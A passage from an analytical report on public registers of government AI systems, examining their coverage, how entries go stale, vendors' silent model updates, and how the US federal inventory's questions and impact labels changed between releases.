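Closer questioning of agencies can only partly explain the longer list, though it was the explanation the technology department gave. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes interviews with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Six more agencies had reported one but withdrew it after deciding that it didn't meet the definition. Such interviews are good for removing wrong entries, but they can't uncover a system at an agency that answered "none". Agencies could also submit late additions, and some may have read the question more carefully after the embarrassment of the first year.

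KPBS named several projects that were still absent, including Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the university's contract for ChatGPT. These may not be omissions, because a tool for drafting documents doesn't necessarily influence a significant decision. The department also noted that the law's list of affected areas leaves out areas such as tax.

### Comparing registers across 72 countries

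These registers cover different things, so they can't be ranked by their totals. To make registers comparable, Das and Guha collected 8,368 records from national registers and international catalogues that together covered 72 countries. They sorted each source's questions into 23 common fields, such as a system's purpose, its legal basis and whether people can appeal. They then measured how many of these fields each source included and how often its records had them filled in.

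Every source gave the name of the system and the organisation responsible for it. Questions that would help someone challenge a system were much rarer. Only the US inventory included questions about appeals, and only the Dutch and US ones included any about risks.

The US inventory had the most fields, 21 of the 23, but the lowest average completion rate, at 54.9%. The registers of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore all reached 100%, though Argentina's has only five of the fields and Singapore's has eight. A US entry with half its fields blank can still contain more information than a complete Argentine one. Some of the US blanks may come from the safeguard questions, which agencies don't have to answer for most entries.

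The share of register entries that are working systems also varies widely between countries. Among records that gave a stage, 49.5% of systems were operational, compared with 91% in the Dutch register. In Canada's federal register, which dates from 2025, 44% of systems were still in development, close to the 44.6% in the US inventory. Comparing the Canadian and Dutch totals without looking at the stages would therefore mean comparing a list that includes many plans and prototypes with one made up almost entirely of working systems.

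Das and Guha then checked whether separate lists for the same country contained the same systems. Their main comparison was with Public Sector Tech Watch (PSTW), a European catalogue of technology in government. They used only the PSTW records with AI as the main technology. They generated 490 possible matches from names, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, and accepted 81 after reviewing them by hand.

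Norway's register agreed best with PSTW, containing 48 of PSTW's 65 Norwegian records, or 74%. The French register contained 21% of PSTW's French records, the Dutch one 5% and the British one 4%. Das and Guha also used a second catalogue, compiled by the Policy Innovation Lab and the US Agency for International Development, but it had ten records or fewer for each country they compared. Only one of its ten US records matched an entry in the federal inventory.

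### Estimating a total from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Biologists count fish in a similar way, with a method called capture-recapture. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50, and 20 have marks. Since 40% of the second catch is marked, the original 100 were probably about 40% of all the fish, so the lake has around 250.

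For registers, let *n1* be the number of entries on the first list, *n2* the number on the second, and *m* the number on both. The estimate is:

total = *n1* × *n2* / *m*

Das and Guha published the counts but did not estimate totals. The totals in this table are new calculations from their figures. The last column gives a 95% range for each total, calculated with a standard correction for small overlaps. The range accounts only for chance and is valid only if the method's assumptions hold.

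| Country | Entries in national register | Entries in PSTW | In both | Estimated total | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 | 210 to 270 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 | 340 to 740 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 | 890 to 4,310 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 | 10,900 to 40,000 |

The Norwegian estimate looks reasonable. The two lists together contain 196 different systems, so about 46 would be on neither. The French estimate is less certain but could be right. For the Netherlands, the formula gives about 28,000 systems, which is very hard to believe. Central government organisations reported 433 to the Court of Audit, including ones that had ended. A scan of AI across the Dutch public sector, including municipalities, found 102 applications in use and 95 in trials, according to Innovation Origins. Sampling error can't explain the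 gap, because even the bottom of the estimate's range is above 10,000.

### Why the Dutch estimate fails

The main problem is that the two Dutch lists count different things. The Dutch register covers algorithms, and according to the Court of Audit's report, every AI system is an algorithm but many algorithms are not AI. A program that applies the law's rules step by step to decide who gets a benefit could be in the register, but it would not belong among PSTW's AI records. If only 150 of the register's 1,507 entries were AI, and all nine matches were among them, the estimate would fall to 2,800, which is still high but a tenth of the original figure. The 150 is illustrative because nobody has sorted the entries this way.

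The formula can't produce a total smaller than the longer list. Even if all 168 PSTW records had matched, the Dutch estimate would have been 1,507, more than three times the Court of Audit's count. Better matching alone could not have reconciled the two figures. Someone would first have to separate the AI from the other algorithms and restrict both lists to the same bodies, because the court surveyed only central government.

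The lists may also divide AI into entries differently, as US agencies do. Das and Guha accepted only one-to-one matches, so if one list had a single entry for a chatbot and the other had three, two of the three would be left unmatched and raise the estimate.

Missed matches have the same effect. A system can have a Dutch project name in one list and an English description in the other, and Das and Guha rejected pairs when the evidence was ambiguous. They had no complete list of true matches to check against, so they couldn't calculate how many they had missed. If they found only half of the true matches in the French data, the correct overlap would be 34 and the estimate would drop from 565 to 282.

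Differences in timing also create false gaps. The method assumes that the same systems exist when each list is made, but AI projects start and stop too quickly for that. About a third of the systems in the Court of Audit's survey had already ended, and PSTW has a large share of pilots. When a trial ends before a government starts its register, it can appear in the catalogue but not in the register, and the formula counts it as a gap in the register.

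All of these problems tend to make the estimate too high. If the remaining two assumptions fail, the estimate can be too low, so Norway's 242 could be wrong even though it looks sensible.

One assumption is that the lists are independent. If the compilers of a catalogue copy entries from the national register, the overlap will be large even if both lists miss many systems. On its own, Norway's 74% overlap could mean either that its register is fairly complete or that the two lists drew on the same sources.

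Lists can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when one is built to leave out whatever is on the other. In *Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, Coglianese and Fu gathered 592 uses from US agency inventories about three years after the 2020 order, then searched the web and legal journals for unlisted uses and found another 161. This was a good way to find possible missing entries, though some of the 161 may have been exempt or already retired. It can't support a two-list estimate, because the formula divides by the overlap between the lists, which here is zero by design. If they had also recorded the listed uses that turned up in their web search, they would have had an overlap.

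The other assumption is that every system has the same chance of being listed. A well-known chatbot is likely to appear in both a register and a catalogue, while a scoring feature inside purchased software may appear in neither. Well-known systems then account for most of the matches, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Some systems have no chance of being listed, even with more lists of the same kind, because an office can't register or publicise AI that it doesn't know it has.

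### What a sound estimate would need

A better approach is to choose offices at random and search each one thoroughly. Before starting, auditors would agree on a definition of AI, a date and a rule for what counts as one system. They would go through each office's contracts, software and projects, interview its staff, and only then look at the register. They would estimate the register's coverage as the share of the systems they found that were also in it.

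Suppose a government has 400 offices of similar size and auditors search 40 of them. They find 120 systems that should be in the register, of which 78 are, so they estimate its coverage at 65%. Because they searched a tenth of the offices, they would estimate 1,200 systems in all, about 420 of them missing from the register. If systems were omitted independently, the margin of error on the 65% would be about 9 percentage points. In practice it would be wider, because omissions cluster. When nobody asks an office about its AI, as happened in most of the Small Business Administration, the register omits every system that office uses.

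Real offices also differ greatly in how much AI they have. In the Dutch survey, 88% of organisations had no more than three systems in use, while the police had 23. In the US inventory, the five largest agencies account for 58.2% of the entries. A simple random sample could miss all the heavy users, so auditors should search all of them and a random sample of the rest.

The Court of Audit's survey met some of these requirements. The court used one definition, got an answer from every organisation it surveyed and compared the results with the register. But it chose organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses instead of at random, and it relied on what they reported. It could have improved the estimate by searching a random sample of the 70 organisations in depth and counting the systems missing from their own lists.

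California could do something similar without searching every agency. In the second inventory, 165 agencies reported from the start that they had no high-risk system. The state could examine 30 of them, chosen at random. If three turned out to have one, the best estimate would be that about 16 or 17 of the 165 did. If none did, the state could be about 95% confident that no more than one in ten had missed a system, provided the examiners checked contracts and software themselves instead of asking the same officials again.

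## How entries go out of date between updates

Even a search that thorough shows the systems only as they were on a single date. Officials then start, change and switch off systems, but the register stays the same until someone corrects it. How inaccurate it becomes depends on how fast the systems change and how long officials wait between corrections.

### Calculating freshness

Freshness is the share of entries that match reality at a given moment. Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999), in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used this measure to study search engines, which keep copies of web pages and have to revisit the originals because nobody notifies them of changes. An agency's AI office has much the same problem with systems that other offices run.

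Their model assumes that items change at random but at a steady average rate, λ (lambda), here measured per year. In a very short time *dt*, a share λ × *dt* of the entries that are still true becomes false. The share still true after *t* years is therefore

e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. If λ is 0.5, 61% of the entries are still true after a year. The other 39% have become false, which is fewer than the half that a rate of 0.5 might suggest, because some of the changes hit entries that were already false.

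Suppose officials check every entry every *T* years and correct whatever is wrong. Just before a check, the share still true is e^(−λT). People use the list throughout the cycle, though, so the average matters more to them. Averaging e^(−λt) over the time between two checks gives

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Entries also go out of date between the update and its publication. If this delay is *L* years, each edition is already *L* years old when readers receive it, and they rely on it until it is *L* + *T* years old. The delay multiplies both results by e^(−λL).

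The table assumes λ is 0.5. Its last column adds a 113-day delay, the time between the December 2025 deadline for sending entries to OMB and OMB's release of the combined file in April 2026.

| Time between checks | True just before a check | Average, published at once | Average, published after 113 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 61% | 79% | 67% |
| Six months | 78% | 88% | 76% |
| Three months | 88% | 94% | 81% |
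| One month | 96% | 98% | 84% |

With yearly checks, the publication delay reduces average freshness from 79% to 67%. Quarterly checks with the same delay would average 81%, only slightly better than yearly checks that the government published immediately. Even constant checking could not raise the average above 86% with this delay, because 14% of the entries would already be false on the day of release.

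The agencies' own files were due on January 28, only 37 days after the submission deadline. On the same assumptions, those files would average 75%, so an agency's website is usually the best place to start for someone who wants to know about that agency's AI. The figure would be lower for an agency that posted late and higher for one that corrected its file before posting.

### How fast one field changes

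The 0.5 is an assumption, but the inventory has enough data to estimate λ for one field, the stage of development. Das and colleagues matched 2024 entries to 2025 entries for the same uses, mostly by title, and compared their stages. Of the 1,261 uses with a known stage in both years, 802 had not changed stage. If the two editions are taken to be a year apart, λ is about 0.45, the value for which e^(−λ) equals 802/1,261.

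Dividing the 459 changed entries by 1,261 gives 0.36, which is too low because a use that moved from development to pilot to deployment within the year would count as one change.

The rate varies widely by stage. The rates and averages below are new calculations from Das and colleagues' counts. The total includes 24 uses that agencies had already retired in 2024.

| Stage in 2024 | Uses | Same stage in 2025 | λ | Average freshness with yearly checks |
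|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 523 | 269 | 0.66 | 73% |
| Pilot | 163 | 62 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Deployed | 551 | 450 | 0.20 | 91% |
| All | 1,261 | 802 | 0.45 | 80% |

Most pilots had moved to another stage by the next edition, as one would expect of limited tests, so readers can trust the label "deployed" more than "pilot".

These are rates of reported change, and the real rates are probably higher. ICE's interview translation tool went into use in June 2025, but the next inventory still listed it as in pre-deployment, so this method would count it as unchanged. About 800 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025. If all of them had stopped being true, λ would be 0.94, but many of those uses may just have new names. Other errors inflate the rates. Agencies moved 21 uses from deployed back to pilot or pre-deployment, and a few of these moves may be corrections, or may have happened because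 agencies read the form differently after its list of stages changed.

The assumption that changes happen randomly at a steady rate is also only approximate. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested it by visiting about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted curve. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still calls this assumption the most standard in the field. But government systems probably change in bunches, around budget years, contract renewals and deadlines. If most changes come soon after the yearly check, the list will be less accurate than the formula predicts for most of the year.

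Fields also change together. Ten fields with a λ of 0.05 each would give the whole entry a λ of 0.5 only if they changed independently. Retiring a system can make several answers in its entry false at once, and a central office can rewrite the same answer for every system in its agency. Of the 110 uses that gained an answer about security authorisation between 2024 and 2025, 105 were at the Justice Department. When many entries change at once, the long-run average freshness stays the same, but freshness in any one year can be far from it. An auditor who samples 50 entries from one agency also learns less than they would from 50 independent entries, since one decision may have changed all of them.

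The model leaves out new systems because freshness measures only the entries already on the list. An inventory could be 100% fresh and still omit every system an agency had started since the last data call. A system that starts on a random day waits six months on average for the next yearly data call. Agencies then had 37 days to publish, so it would take about seven months on average for the public to find the system in the agency's file, even if everyone followed the rules. Mobile Fortify, the immigration agents' face-recognition app, took eight months to appear, but a yearly calendar can produce a gap that long without anyone making a mistake.

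If an agency starts 40 systems a year, OMB's combined file would be missing about 32 of them on an average day, 20 because of the yearly cycle and 12 because of the 113-day delay.

### Which entries to check most often

When an office can't check everything more often, concentrating on the entries that change fastest can be a mistake. Cho and Garcia-Molina compared visiting every page equally often with visiting each page in proportion to its rate of change. They proved that the equal schedule never gives a lower average freshness, whatever the mix of rates.

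This is because a correction to a fast-changing item doesn't last. In one example, one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the search engine can make one visit a day. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a half chance that the page has already changed and the new copy will stay correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. For the fast page, the same calculation gives a half chance of a copy that stays correct for an eighteenth of a day, so the expected gain is one thirty-sixth of a day. Visiting the slow page therefore gains nine times as much.

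The equal schedule isn't the best one either. The table shows another of their examples, in which five items change between one and five times a day and share five checks a day. The bottom row is a new calculation with the same formula.

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily checks for the highest freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Daily checks for the lowest age | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
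| Daily checks for the highest freshness, if the fifth item counts double | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0 | 2.06 |

To get the highest freshness, the search engine should never check the item that changes fastest. Its copy of that item would be wrong nearly all the time, but its copies of the other four would be right more often. That may be acceptable for a search engine, but it is a bad way to treat a system that scores people in immigration proceedings.

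One way to avoid this result is to measure age instead, meaning how long an item has been out of date, with zero for items that are still correct. The age of an outdated item keeps growing until it is checked, so the schedule that keeps age lowest checks all five items, with the fastest-changing checked slightly more often than the rest. Age seems the better measure for oversight, because an entry that has been wrong for three years has probably misled more people than one that went wrong last week.

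The other way is to give important items more weight. Doubling the fifth item's weight takes it from no checks to about two of the five each day and leaves the fourth item with none. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact rule for weighted items checked at random times. The rule divides an item's importance by its rate of change and drops the item only if the result is at or below a threshold, which depends on how many checks are available. The paper also turns this solution into a regular schedule, which achieved 99% of the best possible result in its experiments. With a high enough weight, a high-impact system would stay on the schedule however often it changed.

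Federal AI uses change slowly enough that this choice matters much less. Suppose officials can make an average of one check per entry per year, and the stage field changes at the rates estimated above. Among uses that agencies had not already retired, equal checks would keep the field correct 79.7% of the time and proportional checks 78.7%. The best schedule, which checks pilots about 1.4 times a year and deployed uses about 0.7 times, would reach 80.6%. Checking everything twice a year would reach 89% but would double the work. The best schedule would leave out pilots only if officials could check fewer than about 22 of every 100 entries a year.

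An agency would therefore gain little from adjusting its schedule by stage, but checking high-impact systems more often looks worthwhile. The 2025 inventory had about 227 deployed, high-impact entries. Checking those every quarter and everything else once a year would add 681 checks to the 3,611 in a yearly round, or 19%. At a λ of 0.5, this would raise the average freshness of the high-impact entries from 79% to 94%. The work would grow by somewhat more than 19%, because these entries have nine more questions to answer.

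### Silent model updates

All of these schedules work only if the official who answers the data call can find out whether something has changed. That may be impossible when the model runs on a supplier's computers. In the 2025 inventory, about 63% of the entries that had to report how the agency obtained the AI named a vendor or a combination of in-house and outside work. Not all of these entries describe remotely hosted models, but the supplier often knows about changes that the agency is unaware of.

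*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies what suppliers disclose. It defines a silent update as one that significantly changes how an AI system behaves for its users without the supplier announcing it. The supplier can retrain or compress the model. It can also keep the same model and change the standing instructions it receives, the filters that block some answers, the documents it searches or the rules that route requests to different models. Any of these changes can affect the output while the product's name stays the same.

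They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the channel by which other software sends requests to a model. The scorecard had 29 questions in seven groups:

- whether customers can identify and fix a version
- whether the company keeps a public record of changes
- whether its chatbot and API use the same model
- how it retires old models
- whether its safety tests refer to the version on sale
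- whether customers can reproduce a result
- whether outsiders can monitor the model

The average score was 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, but only five documented a way to stay on a fixed version. Some names are aliases, which the company can switch to a newer model at any time, and only two companies published a list of the version each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a public record of changes, but only two flagged those relevant to safety. None of the seven companies to which the question applied disclosed the exact version running in its chatbot.

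Seven of the nine companies published quantitative safety results for their models, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one the company had tested.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, which are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run other developers' models for customers. Six met three of four criteria. Compressing a model can affect its answers, but only Together AI disclosed how much it had compressed each one. Another host, Replicate, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can check that nothing has changed. These two examples show that this kind of disclosure is technically possible.

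A correct entry can also look wrong when a cloud host keeps offering a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's service listed it until September 10. An official who relied on Anthropic's notice could have marked a system using the model through Amazon as retired 143 days before it stopped working.

An unpinned model can change quickly while its name stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases, or about six a year. The company documented these releases, but a customer who recorded only the name would have had no reason to edit the record. At six releases a year (λ = 6), a yearly check would keep a "model version" field correct about 17% of the time, and a quarterly check 52%. No realistic schedule of checks can keep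 up with that rate. Instead, the agency could stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, or the supplier could report each change as it happens.

The US inventory doesn't ask for the model version, but an update of this kind would still affect the answers about safeguards. An agency that tested a high-impact system before deployment can truthfully answer "yes" to the testing question for years, even if the supplier has since replaced the model. The entry would be accurate, but it would mislead an overseer about what the agency had tested.

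Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their scorecard can't show how often silent updates happen. Low scores don't prove frequent changes, since a company could in principle disclose very little about a model it never changes. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind it.

They propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger:

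- A capability trigger would require a full new safety evaluation if a model's performance or its pattern of refusals shifted beyond a set threshold, or if it gained a dangerous ability.
- A drift trigger would require new documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts moved too far from earlier ones.
- A component trigger would require the company to log and disclose, within a fixed time, any change to parts such as the standing instructions, filters, search documents or routing.

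Component triggers look the most useful for an inventory, because the supplier knows when it has changed a filter and nobody has to agree on how much change is too much. However, they would produce many notices about changes with no practical effect. The other two triggers depend on thresholds that nobody has settled yet, and companies could tune their models to pass the fixed tests while behaviour changed elsewhere.

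An agency could run its own drift test by sending a tool the same questions every month and comparing the answers, but contracts may prevent this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through clauses against building competing products. The clauses on competing products may not apply to an agency testing a tool it uses, since it isn't building a competitor, but Cohere's terms ban benchmarking outright.

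### Departing staff and unrecorded retirements

Other changes happen inside the agency, and knowledge of them can be lost when the person who knows about them leaves. The Small Business Administration could not explain its unpublished 2024 inventory for this reason, and the same can happen with a single entry. Since 2025 the public file has included a contact email, which helps readers only while someone answers it. A shared office mailbox would be more likely than a personal address to keep being answered after someone resigns.

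A system becomes orphaned when it keeps running after the last person responsible for it has left. Nobody then answers the data call for it, and its entry either disappears or stays unchanged. At a λ of 0.5 changes per year, an entry that misses one yearly check has a 37% chance of still being accurate at the next one, compared with 61% if the check had been done. The audits of the federal inventory do not count orphaned systems, so it isn't clear how common they are.

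Indirect evidence suggests that the staff who would catch such problems are in short supply. At an October 2026 conference, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said that always keeping a human in the loop to supervise AI was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. Rojas did not mention the inventory, but an agency that lacks the staff to supervise its AI is unlikely to have many people free to update descriptions of it. Officials from other agencies at the same event were more optimistic and described building up their AI governance.

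Retirement is easy to miss because it can happen without a decision. A contract runs out or a team moves to a newer tool, and nobody needs approval to stop using the old one. Retirement is also the most common reason a deployed entry's listed stage becomes wrong. Of the 101 deployed uses in Das and colleagues' data that had changed stage by 2025, 80 had been retired. Across all stages, agencies retired 19% of the matched uses not already retired in 2024.

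Under the rules, a use that ended after the 2024 inventory should have appeared once more in 2025, marked as retired. If roughly 9% of the 2025 entries were marked this way, as FedScoop reported, there were about 325 of them. Das and colleagues matched 258 of these to entries from 2024. Fewer than 70 remain to explain the roughly 800 entries from 2024 that had no match, so more than 700 disappeared without a recognisable successor or a recorded retirement.

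Most of the missing entries may have innocent explanations. Agencies renamed, merged and split entries, and they moved common commercial uses to the separate form. Agencies may also have retired some systems without recording it. An outsider can't tell which of these happened, because the inventory doesn't show why an entry is missing.

Even an entry marked as retired now contains less information than it used to. The 2024 form had a field for the date a use ended, but the 2025 form dropped it and kept only the start date. In July 2026, DHS marked four uses as retired, including the Hurricane Score. Someone whose immigration supervision became stricter that May can learn from the file that ICE no longer uses the score, but not whether ICE was still using it then.

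## How each yearly release rewrites the one before

When OMB dropped the retirement date from its form, readers lost information even though no agency had missed a deadline or given a false answer. Das and colleagues found similar losses throughout the US inventory. OMB changes the questions, agencies change the labels that determine which questions they must answer, and new answers replace old ones with no record of the difference. Das and colleagues compare the result to a palimpsest, a manuscript page that someone has scraped and written over, with traces of the older text still visible.

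### Finding the same system in two releases

Before the researchers could compare answers, they had to work out which entries in different years described the same system. A persistent identifier, a code that stays with a system even if its name changes, would have made this easy. But the 2024 file had no column for identifiers, the 2023 and 2025 files used different formats, and 704 of the 2025 entries had no identifier. The researchers first tried to link entries by identical identifiers and found no matches.

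A program matched entries by title, and only within the same agency. It linked entries whose titles were identical apart from differences such as capital letters and the word "AI". If several entries shared a title, it used the bureau to tell them apart. It also linked two entries if one title began with the other and the shorter title had at least 40 characters. These rules produced 1,162 links between entries from 2024 and 2025.

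For the remaining entries, the program gave every possible pair a similarity score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

It then chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score in each agency. One researcher reviewed the 186 pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles. The researcher accepted 170 of them, which brought the total to 1,332 links.

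Without that review, the scores could not have shown which entries were the same system. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system, though they scored only 0.51. "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and "NBS Virtual Assistant", from the 2023 and 2024 files, scored slightly higher, at 0.56, but the reviewer could not tell whether they matched.

The links cover 62% of the 2024 entries and 37% of the 2025 entries. The uses in the unmatched 2024 entries may not have ended, and those in the unmatched 2025 entries may not be new. If an agency renamed a system and rewrote its answers in the same year, the researchers may well have failed to link the two entries, so they may have undercounted the rewriting. They could follow only 150 uses through all three releases, about a fifth of the 710 listed in 2023.

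### Questions that came and went

The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, and only eight subjects appear in all three.

Readers lost very little from some of the cuts. In 2024, OMB asked four questions about computing resources, such as how long a team had waited for developer tools, and the Justice Department left all four blank for its 189 entries. When OMB simplified the wording of its question about whether an agency had bought or built a system, the share of blanks fell from about 20% to under 3%.

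A higher response rate can hide a loss of detail, though. In 2023, agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and 44.4% of entries listed a technique. OMB didn't ask about techniques in 2024. In 2025 it offered a fixed list, and the share rose to 99.3%, but an agency that might once have written "convolutional neural network" could now choose "computer vision".

OMB also cut other questions whose answers an overseer would want. The 2024 form asked whether documentation, such as a model's performance figures and intended use, was available for review. Only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation. OMB then dropped the question, so the inventory can't be used to check whether that has improved. OMB also stopped asking whether a system could take a significant action without direct human involvement, whether people could opt out, and what agencies had done about differences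 in performance between demographic groups. It did add questions about operator training and fail-safes.

At least one question disappeared because the requirement behind it was dropped. The 2024 memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, required agencies to let people choose a human alternative where practicable. Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), does not include an opt-out among its seven minimum safeguards. Someone who opens only the 2025 file will see no sign that agencies ever had to answer the question.

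### Labels that switch questions off

The label on a use determines whether the agency has to answer the safeguard questions. Das and colleagues linked 272 uses that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 to their 2025 entries. By then, agencies had labelled 228 of them high-impact and 28 not high-impact. They put the other 16 in a new category, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact". This category is for uses whose purpose OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, but which the agency decides don't meet the definition.

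An agency has to justify the "presumed" label in the inventory, but it can move a use directly to "not high-impact" without giving a reason. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved this way.

One of the 16 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service used by the Justice Department. The department described its outputs identically in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it labelled the use rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 it moved the use to the "presumed" category, with the stock sentence it gave for every such decision, and no longer had to answer that question.

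Altogether, 44 of the 272 linked uses, or 16%, left the highest category. Brookings matched uses by agency and name and found nearly the same share, with 175 keeping the label and 32 losing it. But Brookings counted 351 rights- or safety-impacting entries in 2024, so 79 of them are missing from the 272. The share that left would be 13% if all 79 had kept an equivalent label and 35% if none had.

Agencies also moved uses in the other direction. They labelled 13 uses high-impact that had been neither rights- nor safety-impacting the year before, and they put another 44 such uses in the "presumed" category. Those 44 are not downgrades, because the agencies newly acknowledged that the uses' purposes were on OMB's list. Only 16 of the 110 entries in that category are known to be downgrades.

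The written reasons are often poor. The category has 109 of them, but some are repeated word for word, leaving only 69 different texts. In several Energy Department entries, the reason given is that the impact "has not been determined", which justifies postponing the decision but not deciding that a use isn't high-impact. Customs and Border Protection justified its label for face matching at airline check-in by describing it as optional for travellers. That may matter for consent, but it doesn't show how much the airline or the agency relies on the match.

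Similar uses can also get different labels. Veterans Affairs listed two lines of ultrasound scanner, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95, with the same output. It labelled both rights- and safety-impacting in 2024, but only the Vivid iq high-impact in 2025. Brookings also found that two agencies within Homeland Security applied the labels differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the "presumed" category whenever an output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled uses high-impact even while noting that the output was not the sole basis. Brookings thinks some of these differences come from different readings of the rules, and others may reflect real differences in security.

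### Blank answers about safeguards

Even when a use keeps its high-impact label, the inventory may not describe its safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed, high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about managing risk. This figure counts answers such as "in process" as missing, so it includes both questions that agencies left blank and work that they reported as unfinished.

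Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of the 227 deployed, high-impact uses, or 45%. Only 18.1% reported an established operator training programme. The Justice Department answered "in progress" for every use, and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. The safeguards were not due until April 2026, so "in progress" was a legitimate answer at the time, but readers could not tell from a blank whether work had begun.

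Only 26 of the linked uses had to answer the impact assessment question in both 2024 and 2025. Nine of them had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025, and none changed the other way. But 26 uses are too few to establish whether reporting on safeguards got worse across the government.

### New answers over old ones

Questions that stayed on the form allow a better comparison. The table shows three that Das and colleagues followed, using only linked entries for which an answer was required in both years.

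| Question | Uses compared | Blank in 2024, answered in 2025 | Of these, Justice Department | Answered in 2024, blank in 2025 | Of these, Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |
| Does it involve personal data? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| What data does it use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |

Among all entries that required an answer to the question about security authorisation, the share that had one barely changed, from 46.2% in 2024 to 46.0% in 2025, even though one department supplied most of the new answers and another most of the new blanks.

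Veterans Affairs left the personal data question blank in 2025 for all 159 entries that required an answer, after answering it for nearly all of them the year before. A central decision to publish less, or a mistake in preparing the file, seems more plausible than dozens of officials independently forgetting the same question. At the Interior Department, the answers for 52 linked uses changed from having a security authorisation to not having one. The authorisation often belongs to a larger system that contains the AI, so Interior may only have started interpreting the question differently.

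A new release can drop information that the previous one gave about a system. Veterans Affairs uses the Care Assessment Needs Score to estimate a patient's risk of hospital admission or death. In 2024 the department listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It also named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model, and said the score did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic factors and personally identifiable information blank, although nothing in the entry suggests that the model had changed.

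The 2024 answers were more useful than the blanks that replaced them in 2025, even though one was questionable. It said that a score calculated from individual patients' records involved no identifiable information. Perhaps the department meant that it had removed names before training the model. A reader in 2024 could at least have noticed that the answers seemed inconsistent and asked about them.

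Homeland Security changed its answers about the Hurricane Score, ICE's estimate of how likely someone is to abscond, between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the department identified false positives and bias as risks and described testing and monitoring to address both. Its 2025 entry mentioned only false positives. The department also removed country of origin from the demographic factors it listed. Either ICE had stopped using country of origin in the model or the department had stopped disclosing it, and the difference matters to people whose supervision depended on the score.

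Its answer about challenging a score also changed. In 2024 it reported an established process, and in 2025 it said that rules or operational limits precluded an appeal. A change in OMB's question may partly explain the difference. OMB asked in 2024 about a "fallback and escalation process" for people who wanted to contest an outcome, and in 2025 about an "appeal process". An officer's supervisor might review a disputed score without anyone calling it an appeal. But the department didn't explain the new answer, so ICE may also have withdrawn a remedy that once existed.

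Agencies can also overwrite answers between yearly releases. In its July 2026 update, Homeland Security stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard answers it had already published, FedScoop reported. It also deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that airport security's customer service staff had been using since December 2024. Readers can't tell whether staff stopped using the assistant or the department deleted the entry for another reason.

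### The dispute over "principal basis"

Many of the downgrades depend on whether an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop this was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era policies, thought it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. AI usually informs a person who then decides, and it can be hard to tell how much weight that person gave it. Friedler would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer.

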